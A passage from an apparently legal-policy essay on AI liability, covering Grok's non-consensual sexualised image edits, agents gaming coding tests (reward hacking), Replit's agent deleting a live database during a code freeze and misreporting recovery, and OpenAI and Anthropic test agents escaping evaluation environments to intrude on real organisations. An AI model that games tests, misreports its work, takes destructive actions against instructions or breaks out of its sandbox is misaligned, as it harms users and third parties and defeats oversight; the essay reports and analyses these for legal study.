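The risk-utility test works better here, because jurors can count the injury to the person pictured regardless of what she or the user expected. They would weigh it against the value of image editing to everyone else, including performers who want sexual pictures of themselves and people making jokes like Musk's. Strictly, the benefits also include the pleasure users took in undressing strangers in images, though jurors seem very unlikely to give that any weight.

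Berger Montague overstates the case when it claims that several of the alternatives would each have prevented all the images. Red teaming finds weaknesses but doesn't fix them. A model trained without pornography may still be able to draw a bikini. A classifier can detect a bikini but not consent, so it would also block performers and swimwear shops.

Keeping such edits out of Grok's public replies would have inconvenienced users very little. The performer could still have made her picture in private, and Doe would not have woken to find hers on X. A determined abuser could have posted the image himself, but only from his own account. Deleting a picture when the person in it complains is also easy, and would have spared Doe most of the three days she endured.

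There is some evidence that safer designs were already on the market. One girl in the teenagers' lawsuit learned from law enforcement that her stepfather had used Grok because it responded to his prompts more readily than other models did, her lawyer told Michigan Public (2026). This account is second-hand, and xAI could reply that he would have found another tool. That reply is less plausible for the people who requested sexualised images on X, many of whom would probably never have looked for a forum dedicated to such material. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days.

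xAI could also blame the users, as OpenAI did in *Raine*, but their misuse was foreseeable, because the Taylor Swift videos had made headlines four months before xAI opened the feature to everyone. Grok fails this test more clearly than ChatGPT or Autopilot does, since so little of value depended on the missing safeguards.

### The European ban

On 2 December 2026 the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began to ban "nudification" systems. The European Commission's original proposal for amending the Act did not include this ban. The EU's member governments and Parliament added it in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent.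 A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes two ways a provider, meaning a company that puts the system on the market, can break the ban. It may offer a system intended to make such images, or one where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and reasonable, adequate safeguards are missing. The second route requires no proof of what the provider wanted, so xAI's aims would not matter. It also doesn't depend on what users or the people pictured expected, only on whether the people pictured consented.

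The second route resembles the risk-utility test, but without a general weighing of benefits against harm. Safeguards must suit the particular system, match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the danger, and the provider must account for foreseeable attempts to get round them. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images, so their intent still matters.

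The EU ban would also undercut part of xAI's argument in London, because it counts an image as realistic if it shows the person's face or body credibly, however implausible the scene. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Minnesota has had its own ban since August, with fines of up to $500,000, and xAI failed to block it (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)).

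This clarity comes with a narrow scope. The European ban does not apply to partially nude pictures that leave intimate parts covered. Some of the most explicit edits, such as those putting people in transparent bikinis, would probably fall within it, but many of the 1.8 million images would not, and Doe's picture might not either.

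## Agents that cheat, delete data or break into other systems

AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, have caused losses by doing things nobody asked for, whereas Grok harmed people by doing what its users asked. Some coding agents fake success on their tasks. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' systems. Nearly everyone would call most of this behaviour misaligned, but product liability law offers very little to the people who bore the losses.

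### Faking success on a coding task

A coding agent writes software and usually runs tests to check it. It cheats when it passes the tests by exploiting a flaw in them instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, if a test expects the answer 42, the agent can write a program that only prints 42, and the user sees that every test has passed.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses a broader definition for its cybersecurity tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model cheats if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Another AI model reads the record of each attempt and labels the cheating, but it may miss some, so the institute treats the measured rates as minimums. All five leading models the institute tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK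 tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. That is a problem for users who rely on an agent's own account of its work.

How often a model cheats depends on what it is told and what it sees other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test, or report the fault. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

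Other agents' cheating had a larger effect. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. In one experiment, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all cheats, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still cheated. Warnings from honest agents could work better. In another experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 2 of 80 did so after two warnings.

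Vaid made it impossible to pass every test honestly, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. The ranking of models may also change with the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival. The experiments do show that an agent's low cheating rate when working alone is a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

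### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had already complained that it invented data and misreported its test results.

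When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent admitted ignoring his instructions and said it had panicked. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without reliable access to its causes. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and recovered it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He said the company was separating development databases from those used by live applications, making it easier to restore backups, and adding a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change users' code.

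### The economic loss rule

If Lemkin had never recovered his data, he would have lost money and months of work, but nobody would have been hurt. The economic loss rule would therefore be his main obstacle in a tort claim, as it is for a business whose coding agent fakes its tests.

The Supreme Court of California set out the reasoning in *Seely v. White Motor Co* (1965). A haulier sued to recover his payments and lost profits after buying a truck that bounced too violently for normal use. He won, but only because the maker had given him a warranty. Chief Justice Traynor wrote that a manufacturer may not leave buyers to bear the risk of physical injury, but that a buyer can fairly bear "the risk that the product will not match his economic expectations" unless the manufacturer agrees otherwise. Product law therefore protects some reasonable expectations and leaves others to the contract.

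The rule has an exception for damage to property other than the product itself. Lemkin could have argued that his database was separate from the agent that deleted it. Replit could have answered that he had built the database on its platform with its agent, so the two were one product. Courts also disagree about whether data counts as property. The position is clearer if an agent fakes the tests for software that controls a medical pump and the pump injures a patient, because the injury is physical. The patient could probably sue the pump's maker as well.

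Someone whose only loss is financial has to rely on the contract, and software contracts commonly disclaim warranties and cap damages. Suppose a business pays $200 a month for an agent, the contract caps damages at a year's fees, and the agent causes a $150,000 loss. The business can recover at most $2,400, or 1.6% of its loss. Courts are generally more willing to enforce such terms against businesses than against consumers.

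A contract can still be a sensible way to divide the risk. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that providers can't anticipate how customers will use their agents and don't want to accept a risk they can't measure. But users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent, let alone repair it. Gabison and Xian argue that legislators and courts must first clarify who is liable by default, so that the two sides have something to bargain over. At present a small customer usually accepts the provider's terms. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill whose contents congress.wiki lists, has a title on unconscionable limits to liability and would cover harm to businesses as well as consumers.

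### Agents that left their test environments

Developers test how well their models can hack, partly to decide what safeguards to add before release. They usually run these tests in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure the most the model can do.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models in such a test had broken out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The main model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An investigation by the evaluator METR, summarised by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), found that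 more than 1,200 agents had coordinated by exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outside researchers later found more sites where agents seemingly built by OpenAI had acted without authorisation.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI said that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It also blamed the tests and its own training. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Training had rewarded some earlier cheating. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and perhaps risky, but that it still needed the solution. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, so the intrusion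 did not improve their scores.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise, a mistake similar to that of Christiano's system, which buys apples for someone who wanted oranges.

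That defence does not cover everything the models did. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea. Only the newest model stopped when it realised its target was real, and Anthropic thought even that model had gone too far before stopping. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

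Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. This also helps in judging intent, because a model that reaches the internet after being told it has no access has evidence that the description was wrong, but it has not disobeyed an instruction. Anthropic clearly never wanted its models to attack real companies, but it had not told them where they could look for the target.

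### A model that nobody sold

Section 402A applies to sellers, and OpenAI sold nothing to Hugging Face or anyone else in this incident because it was running its own models on its own tests. If a carmaker's test driver hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian sues for careless driving, and the carmaker's sales don't matter. Similarly, it makes little difference that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a prototype, also took part in the intrusion. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan counts models used only inside a company among the cases that product liability doesn't cover, and prefers negligence as the main basis for suing developers.

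Hugging Face would have some good evidence of negligence. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 5 July its security staff opened an investigation into a related problem, fixed part of it, and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that investigation did not know what the other team's observations meant. A court might find that excusable, especially as the agents used previously unknown flaws, or it might find that a company testing how well its models hack should have made sure such a warning reached the people in charge.

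But the economic loss rule can also defeat a negligence claim. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a long leak from a gas storage site had driven residents out of the area, and local businesses sued over the customers they lost. The California Supreme Court held that they could not recover because they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face has a stronger case because the agents entered its own systems. However, if its losses were mainly the cost of investigating and rebuilding, OpenAI could still argue that they were purely financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care so that victims can recover economic losses when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

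The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, even if there was no physical damage. But the intruder must have acted knowingly or intentionally, and no one at OpenAI chose to break into Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may give no clear answer.

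### What the Senate bills would change

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on agents that hack. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the subcommittee's chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, calls the agents "a product" and says their makers should pay if they build them recklessly. The law professor Paul Ohm testified that state tort law and the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support some claims. He thought criminal law would sometimes fail because prosecutors have to prove intent, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

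Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill the next day or shortly before, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It would amend the anti-hacking law and stops short of strict liability. As 葉 (2026) describes it in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it has separate rules for two groups, both of whom could face lawsuits and criminal charges:

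- people or companies that run an agent, if they know it will recklessly cause hacking damage;
- developers, if they know or should know that their agent can hack, and fail to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The rule for developers would apply a standard close to negligence, whatever anyone intended. It suits the OpenAI incident well, because a company that tests a model's hacking ability can hardly deny knowing about that ability, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would help Lemkin much less, because his agent already had access to the database it deleted, and it would not help a business that paid for faked tests.

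Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closer to those cases. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says it would require agents to act transparently and in the user's best interest, and create a federal registry of trusted agents. An agent that hides a failed test from its user would seem to break that rule. Hugging Face was not a user of the agent, but the draft also aims to protect businesses from the abuse or misuse of agents.

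Other proposals focus on the developer's precautions or on the victim's right to sue. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The same draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If that override extended to state tort claims, victims could lose more than they gained. In the House, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

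The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents at all. Relying on lawsuits makes little sense if the victims have no claim to bring.

Ramakrishnan raises a different objection, that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. Anthropic's review illustrates the problem, because the two organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have known whom to sue if Anthropic had not looked. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough and that government or independent experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

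### How the three failures compare

| Question | Faked coding tests | Replit deletion | Test-environment incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the developer's intent? | Usually, though training may have rewarded it | Yes | Yes for OpenAI; for Anthropic, clearest once a model knew its target was real |
| Against the user's intent? | Yes | Yes | The developer was the user |
| Less safe than an ordinary user could expect? | Often a matter of quality, not safety | Yes | No ordinary user, but outsiders could expect better |
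| Safer design worth its cost? | Probably | Yes | Yes, mainly in the test environment |

The developer's intent is hardest to determine when agents fake tests. Developers tell their models not to cheat, but OpenAI found that training had reinforced some complex cheating. This is the same conflict between rewards and written rules as in the flattering GPT-4o update, except that no developer benefits when customers pay for software that doesn't work. Users can also give conflicting instructions. In Vaid's experiment, the agents that cheated broke an explicit rule, although another sentence in the same prompt said that passing code would be accepted.

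Lemkin's case is simpler because he had said exactly what he wanted. To fix the agent, an engineer might need to know whether it lost track of his instruction or disregarded it, but either way Lemkin didn't get what he asked for.

Some of the safer designs are easier to adopt than others. Keeping a live database away from a development agent is ordinary software practice, and Replit moved to do it soon after the deletion, though it might make the product slightly less convenient for beginners. Reducing cheating is harder, but Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case in Vaid's experiments, which suggests that developers can make models that cheat far less than the worst ones. In hacking tests, removing the model's safeguards lets the developer learn what it can do. The developer could still learn this while checking that the environment is sealed and watching the tests as they run.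 Both companies accepted some delay to improve these controls after the incidents, and the same precautions would have been worth taking earlier.

### What to expect of an agent with a published error rate

Most people who use a coding agent have probably never seen a table of cheating rates. A business with its own engineers may have, and a court would probably expect it to know more than an ordinary consumer.

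Even a low cheating rate makes some cheating likely over many tasks. If a developer publishes a rate of 1% and each task is independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At a rate of 5%, it is more than 99%. A business that gives an agent hundreds of tasks a month should therefore expect some cheating and check the work that matters. These estimates are rough, because the rate on a company's own work may differ from the published one, and tasks may not be independent, since Vaid found that cheating spreads from agent to agent.

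Users can expect an agent to fail sometimes without accepting any particular failure. A bottler may know that one soda bottle in ten thousand explodes, but printing that rate on the label wouldn't make an exploding bottle safe. The soda buyer does have a stronger complaint than the agent's user, because the buyer can't test a bottle without opening it, while the user can read the code the agent writes. But reading all of it would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

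A single rate also treats every failure alike. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to only about one in 23,500, but breaking into a stranger's computers is much worse than faking a test. Someone who chooses an agent knowing that it cheats on one task in a hundred has not agreed to let it delete a database. They could reasonably expect the developer to block actions that can't be undone, or at least to make the agent ask permission first. They could also expect an honest report afterwards, because a user who knows about a failure can often repair it, whereas Lemkin recovered his data only because he did not believe the agent.

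Under the risk-utility test, a developer could not excuse its agent's design by announcing that the agent cheats half the time, as it could if publishing a rate were enough to set expectations. Competitors' much lower rates would count against the design. The published rate may also add to the legal risk for the agent's customers, since Gabison and Xian point out that a business can be liable for choosing or supervising an agent carelessly. A firm that used an agent with a published cheating rate of 50% on a client's software without checking the results would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

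## Expectations written into statute: the EU directive and the AI LEAD Act

Since 1985, European Union product liability law has judged products by the safety that people are entitled to expect. The new version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software and applies to products that companies first release or put into use after 8 December 2026. In the United States, a Senate bill called the AI LEAD Act would also treat AI systems as products, but it gives more weight to whether the developer could have chosen a safer design. Under both texts, a developer can be liable for behaviour it never intended.

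### What the directive covers

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Germany seems ready, with new rules that will cover apps, software and AI systems from that day, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria is behind. Consultation on a draft ended there on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, so in a country that misses the deadline they may have to rely on the older law for a while.

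Under the EU directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on a user's phone or on the developer's servers. This includes a free chatbot if a company supplies it commercially, but not open-source software from hobbyists. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product should therefore fail in Europe.

An exclusion for information could revive part of that dispute. The recitals, explanatory notes at the front of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), state that information is not a product and give e-books and media files as examples. A developer could argue that a chatbot's reply is information, much as Character Technologies argued that its characters' words were speech. The argument seems weak when a safeguard failed, but stronger when a chatbot merely repeated a false claim.

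The directive compensates three kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

Any person who suffers such harm can claim, so bystanders don't need a court ruling like *Elmore* to extend protection to them. Companies cannot claim. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. The man whose chatbot praised his restaurant plan would get no compensation, and neither would Jason Lemkin if he had permanently lost his business database.

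### What people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the maker presents the product, with its design, labelling and instructions;
- reasonably foreseeable use;
- any ability to keep learning or gain new features after release;
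- foreseeable effects of other products that people use with it;
- when the maker released it or, if later, gave up control of it;
- safety rules, including rules on cybersecurity;
- recalls and similar interventions;
- the specific needs of the intended users;
- for a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, any failure to do so.

The word "entitled" makes this a judgement about how much safety the public may demand. According to the recitals, courts should analyse objectively what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what any particular person is. A developer could not settle the question in its favour with a survey showing that most people expect chatbots to give dangerous advice, and a driver could not settle it against a carmaker just by sincerely believing that the car could drive itself.

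Companies also can't use disclaimers to lower the standard, because under the directive's recitals they can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". The recitals also treat some misuse as foreseeable, such as misuse that results from a lapse of concentration or from the way children behave. Tesla's manual and OpenAI's usage policies would therefore be weak defences in Europe.

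Under another recital, on products that learn, people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore could not excuse a harmful reply by saying that nobody programmed it.

Article 7 still gives judges little help in deciding how much safety is enough, because its factors have no weights. In *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Nguyen (2026) argues that Australia, which largely copied the EU's 1985 law, should rebuild its version of the test to suit the distinctive defects of AI. The new factors on learning and control partly adapt the European test to AI, but judges will have to develop the standard case by case.

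### *Boston Scientific* and raised risk

The EU's highest court showed how demanding the standard can be in *Boston Scientific* (2015), decided under the old directive. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* describes the facts. Two patients in Germany received pacemakers, and five years later the manufacturer issued an urgent warning about that type. Surgeons replaced both devices, and the patients' insurer sued for the cost, citing expert evidence that the model was 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail early. The company replied that nobody had found a fault in these two pacemakers.

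The two sides also disagreed about whose expectations counted. The company argued for those of a specialist doctor, who knows that no implant is completely safe. The German judges who referred the case leaned towards the patient's. The Court of Justice chose the reasonable expectations of the public at large, taking into account the needs of the people who use the product. Patients who depend on a pacemaker are particularly vulnerable, so they are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety. The court's reasoning did not depend on what the two patients had actually believed.

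The court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, judges may classify all of them as defective without examining each one. Suppose one normal pacemaker in 1,000 fails early. At 20 times that rate, 20 in 1,000 would fail, and judges could classify all 1,000 as defective, including the 980 that would work. The patients' damage was the surgery to replace their pacemakers. For a type of defibrillator with a similar problem, the manufacturer had recommended only deactivating a magnetic switch, and the court left it to German judges to decide whether that was enough.

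Sanchez Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, warns that manufacturers will pass the cost on and may price out poorer patients. He also thinks the court should have considered what doctors expect, because doctors choose these devices. The law firm Kennedys, in *German Federal Court decision on interpretation of a defect*, describes a later German ruling that confined *Boston Scientific* to its facts, and says that European courts are moving towards an objective weighing of risk and utility. If so, judges are using something like the American risk-utility test to decide what people are entitled to expect.

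The 2024 recitals keep a version of the rule. A court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same series as one "already proven to be defective". For AI, this could matter most in medicine. If a diagnostic model turned out to miss tumours 20 times as often as it should, patients might claim the cost of repeat scans before anyone knew whose scans it had misread. The rule adds less for an ordinary chatbot, because the developer can replace the model without surgery on the user, and users who suffered no harm have nothing to claim. Under Article 7, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists.

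### Who controls the risk and who knows about it

Miriam Buiten, whose research on defective AI Nguyen cites, observes that the meaning of "defect" determines how strict product liability is. Makers are almost strictly liable if courts find a defect whenever an AI system causes an accident, but the law works more like negligence if a defect is hard to prove. Buiten would vary the standard with the source of the danger, so that the cost falls on whoever controls the risk and can reduce it most cheaply.

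On her account, makers should pay for production mistakes and for risks that buyers can't easily judge. Users should bear obvious risks, ordinary wear and reckless misuse, except misuse that the maker could have foreseen and cheaply prevented.

The argument for making companies pay for hidden risks is that if buyers can't see that one product is safer, they won't pay more for it, and its maker gains nothing by being careful. Suppose a chatbot costs €20 a month per user to provide and causes an average of €3 in injuries that users don't foresee when they subscribe. Without liability, the price can be €20, and someone who values the service at €21 subscribes, although providing it costs society €23. If the developer has to pay for the injuries, the price rises to €23 and that person doesn't subscribe. The developer can also save part of the €3 by making the chatbot safer.

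Strict liability has drawbacks too. A user who expects full compensation has less reason to be careful with the product or to limit their use of it. Higher prices could also delay the adoption of AI systems that are safer than the people they would replace, or whose benefits go largely to third parties.

Buiten's principle is easy to apply to most chatbots. A user sees only their own conversations, while the developer can test the model, study millions of exchanges and change the model overnight. The principle is harder to apply to Autopilot, because George McGee could have looked at the road but only Tesla could have changed the lockout rules. It is hardest to apply when control is divided among a developer, an operator and a user, or when even the developer can't predict what its model will do. Even then, the developer of an unpredictable model probably knows more about it than anyone else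 and can choose not to release it.

### Proving a defect and defending against the claim

Under the directive, the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

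The presumption for complex cases may matter most for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under the recitals, they do not have to explain how the AI system works to qualify. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A company can escape liability by proving that it never released the product or put it into use, that the defect came from complying with the law, or that the defect probably arose after release. But the last defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the company's control. Developers that run their own models usually have that control.

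A company also has a defence if the defect was undiscoverable, though member states may restrict this defence. The company has to show that the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect while it controlled the product, so its own ignorance is not enough.

The directive divides blame differently from Florida law. A careless claimant may receive less compensation, but a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim. If the crash on Card Sound Road had fallen under the directive and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims all their compensatory damages, not 33%. It could then have tried to recover part of the money from McGee.

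None of this helps people whose losses fall outside the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps and the case for new rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his colleagues disagree about reviving the withdrawn rules. One Green member said that if a phone charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative". The comparison is fair, but the new product liability directive already covers exploding chargers and injuries from software. The harder question is whether developers should also pay for financial losses and discrimination.

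### How the AI LEAD Act defines a defective design

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill classifies any AI system as a product and defines AI systems broadly enough to include a good deal of ordinary software. It would let people sue a developer in federal court on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous.

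The AI LEAD Act's definition of "design" covers much more than what the developer planned. It includes the choice of training data, training, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A bill in the Illinois General Assembly has nearly the same wording. Under this definition, a developer could not argue that flattery or cheating was outside its design because it had specified the opposite. The definition would also leave less reason to argue about whether such behaviour was a manufacturing defect.

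To claim defective design, an injured person would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, as under the Third Restatement. They would not have to prove this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". That exception might help someone who argues that a product, such as a romantic chatbot for young children, should not exist in any form.

The bill leaves unclear whether a person suing under strict liability must show an alternative design. It ties the alternative-design rule to the ground of careless design. The fourth ground, strict liability, borrows the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from section 402A without mentioning alternative designs. An injured person could argue that the consumer expectations test comes with the phrase, so they need no alternative design. A developer would answer that this reading makes the alternative-design rule nearly pointless.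 Congress would do well to settle this before passing the bill.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not have to warn about a risk that is open and obvious to an ordinary user, but this would protect it only against claims about warnings, not design. For users under 18, courts would presume that the risk was not obvious.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer's intent matters only when a user misuses the system. Anyone who uses an AI system counts as a "deployer", and a deployer who intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use can be liable as if they were the developer. If the developer never specified an intended use, courts would infer one from how it marketed and distributed the product. A man who used Grok to digitally undress a stranger could therefore be liable, unless he showed that xAI had intended such use.

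The bill covers far more kinds of harm than the directive, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. The table applies both to losses from earlier cases, assuming the claimant proves everything else.

| Loss | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager's death after talking to a chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| Savings lost on a restaurant that a chatbot praised | No | Yes |
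| A business owner's deleted database | No | Yes |
| Distress and lost reputation from a faked image | Only medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A company's cost of dealing with an intrusion | No | Unclear |

The last answer is unclear because the bill defines harm broadly enough to include a company's losses, but its list of people who may sue names only individuals and attorneys general.

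### Arguments over the bill

Supporters mainly argue that liability changes how companies build products. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) says a strong law makes companies consider safety throughout design and development, not only after something goes wrong. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* adds that it is fair to hold the companies that make these products accountable. The sponsors also say in the bill's findings that predictable rules would help developers innovate.

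The argument from incentives is the strongest of these, especially for defects that users can't see. The promise of predictability is harder to accept, because states could still pass stronger protections and developers would face a federal law on top of existing state laws. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill leaves "manifestly unreasonable" undefined, although who has to produce an alternative design depends on that phrase.

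Critics also object that the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, raises concerns about due process and fairness. Liability for past designs can't make those designs safer, so the argument from incentives doesn't support this part of the bill. The argument for it is that injured people should be compensated, which is more convincing for deaths and injuries, for which developers might already have been liable under state law, than for lost money.

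Barnes & Thornburg also reads the bill as removing the protection that Section 230 gives platforms. That may be optimistic, because the bill doesn't mention Section 230. The bill could also run into free speech problems. The sponsors declare in their findings that it does not implicate expressive speech, but courts would decide that for themselves. One of the listed harms is an offensive "distortion of a person's behavior", which could describe persuasion.

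The bill is not law. In June 2026, AIP's page tracking it, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025), still listed no action after its introduction. If both houses don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### A chatbot whose safeguards weaken

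An invented case shows how the two laws would work. A chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests early in a conversation but only 75% after 300 messages. The developer found this in testing and mentioned on a help page that safeguards may weaken. Karl, an adult, has been discussing his weight with the chatbot for weeks. It first refuses to plan a month-long fast for him but later plans one. He collapses and loses €3,000 in wages while in hospital. He had already spent €2,000 on worthless supplements that the chatbot recommended.

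Under the directive, Karl would argue that the public is entitled to expect a refusal to last as long as the conversation does. Long conversations are a foreseeable use, particularly if the developer built a memory to encourage them, and the help page can't make a defective product safe. A failure rate that rises 25-fold without any sign to the user is hard to defend on the grounds that nobody is entitled to a perfect chatbot, though the developer could fairly make that point.

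Karl has his own chat history and could ask the court to order disclosure of the test results. If he proved the defect, the court could presume that it caused his collapse, since a dangerous fast is the kind of harm a weak safeguard would typically allow. The developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the safeguards worked on the day of release, because it still controls the software. It also could not argue that the problem was undiscoverable, because its own test had found it. A developer that had never run the test would also struggle to make that argument, since OpenAI publicly described this weakness in August 2025. Karl might recover less if he had carelessly ignored advice to see a doctor.

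If the developer launched the chatbot in November 2026, the old directive would apply, unless a later update changed it so substantially that it counted as a new product.

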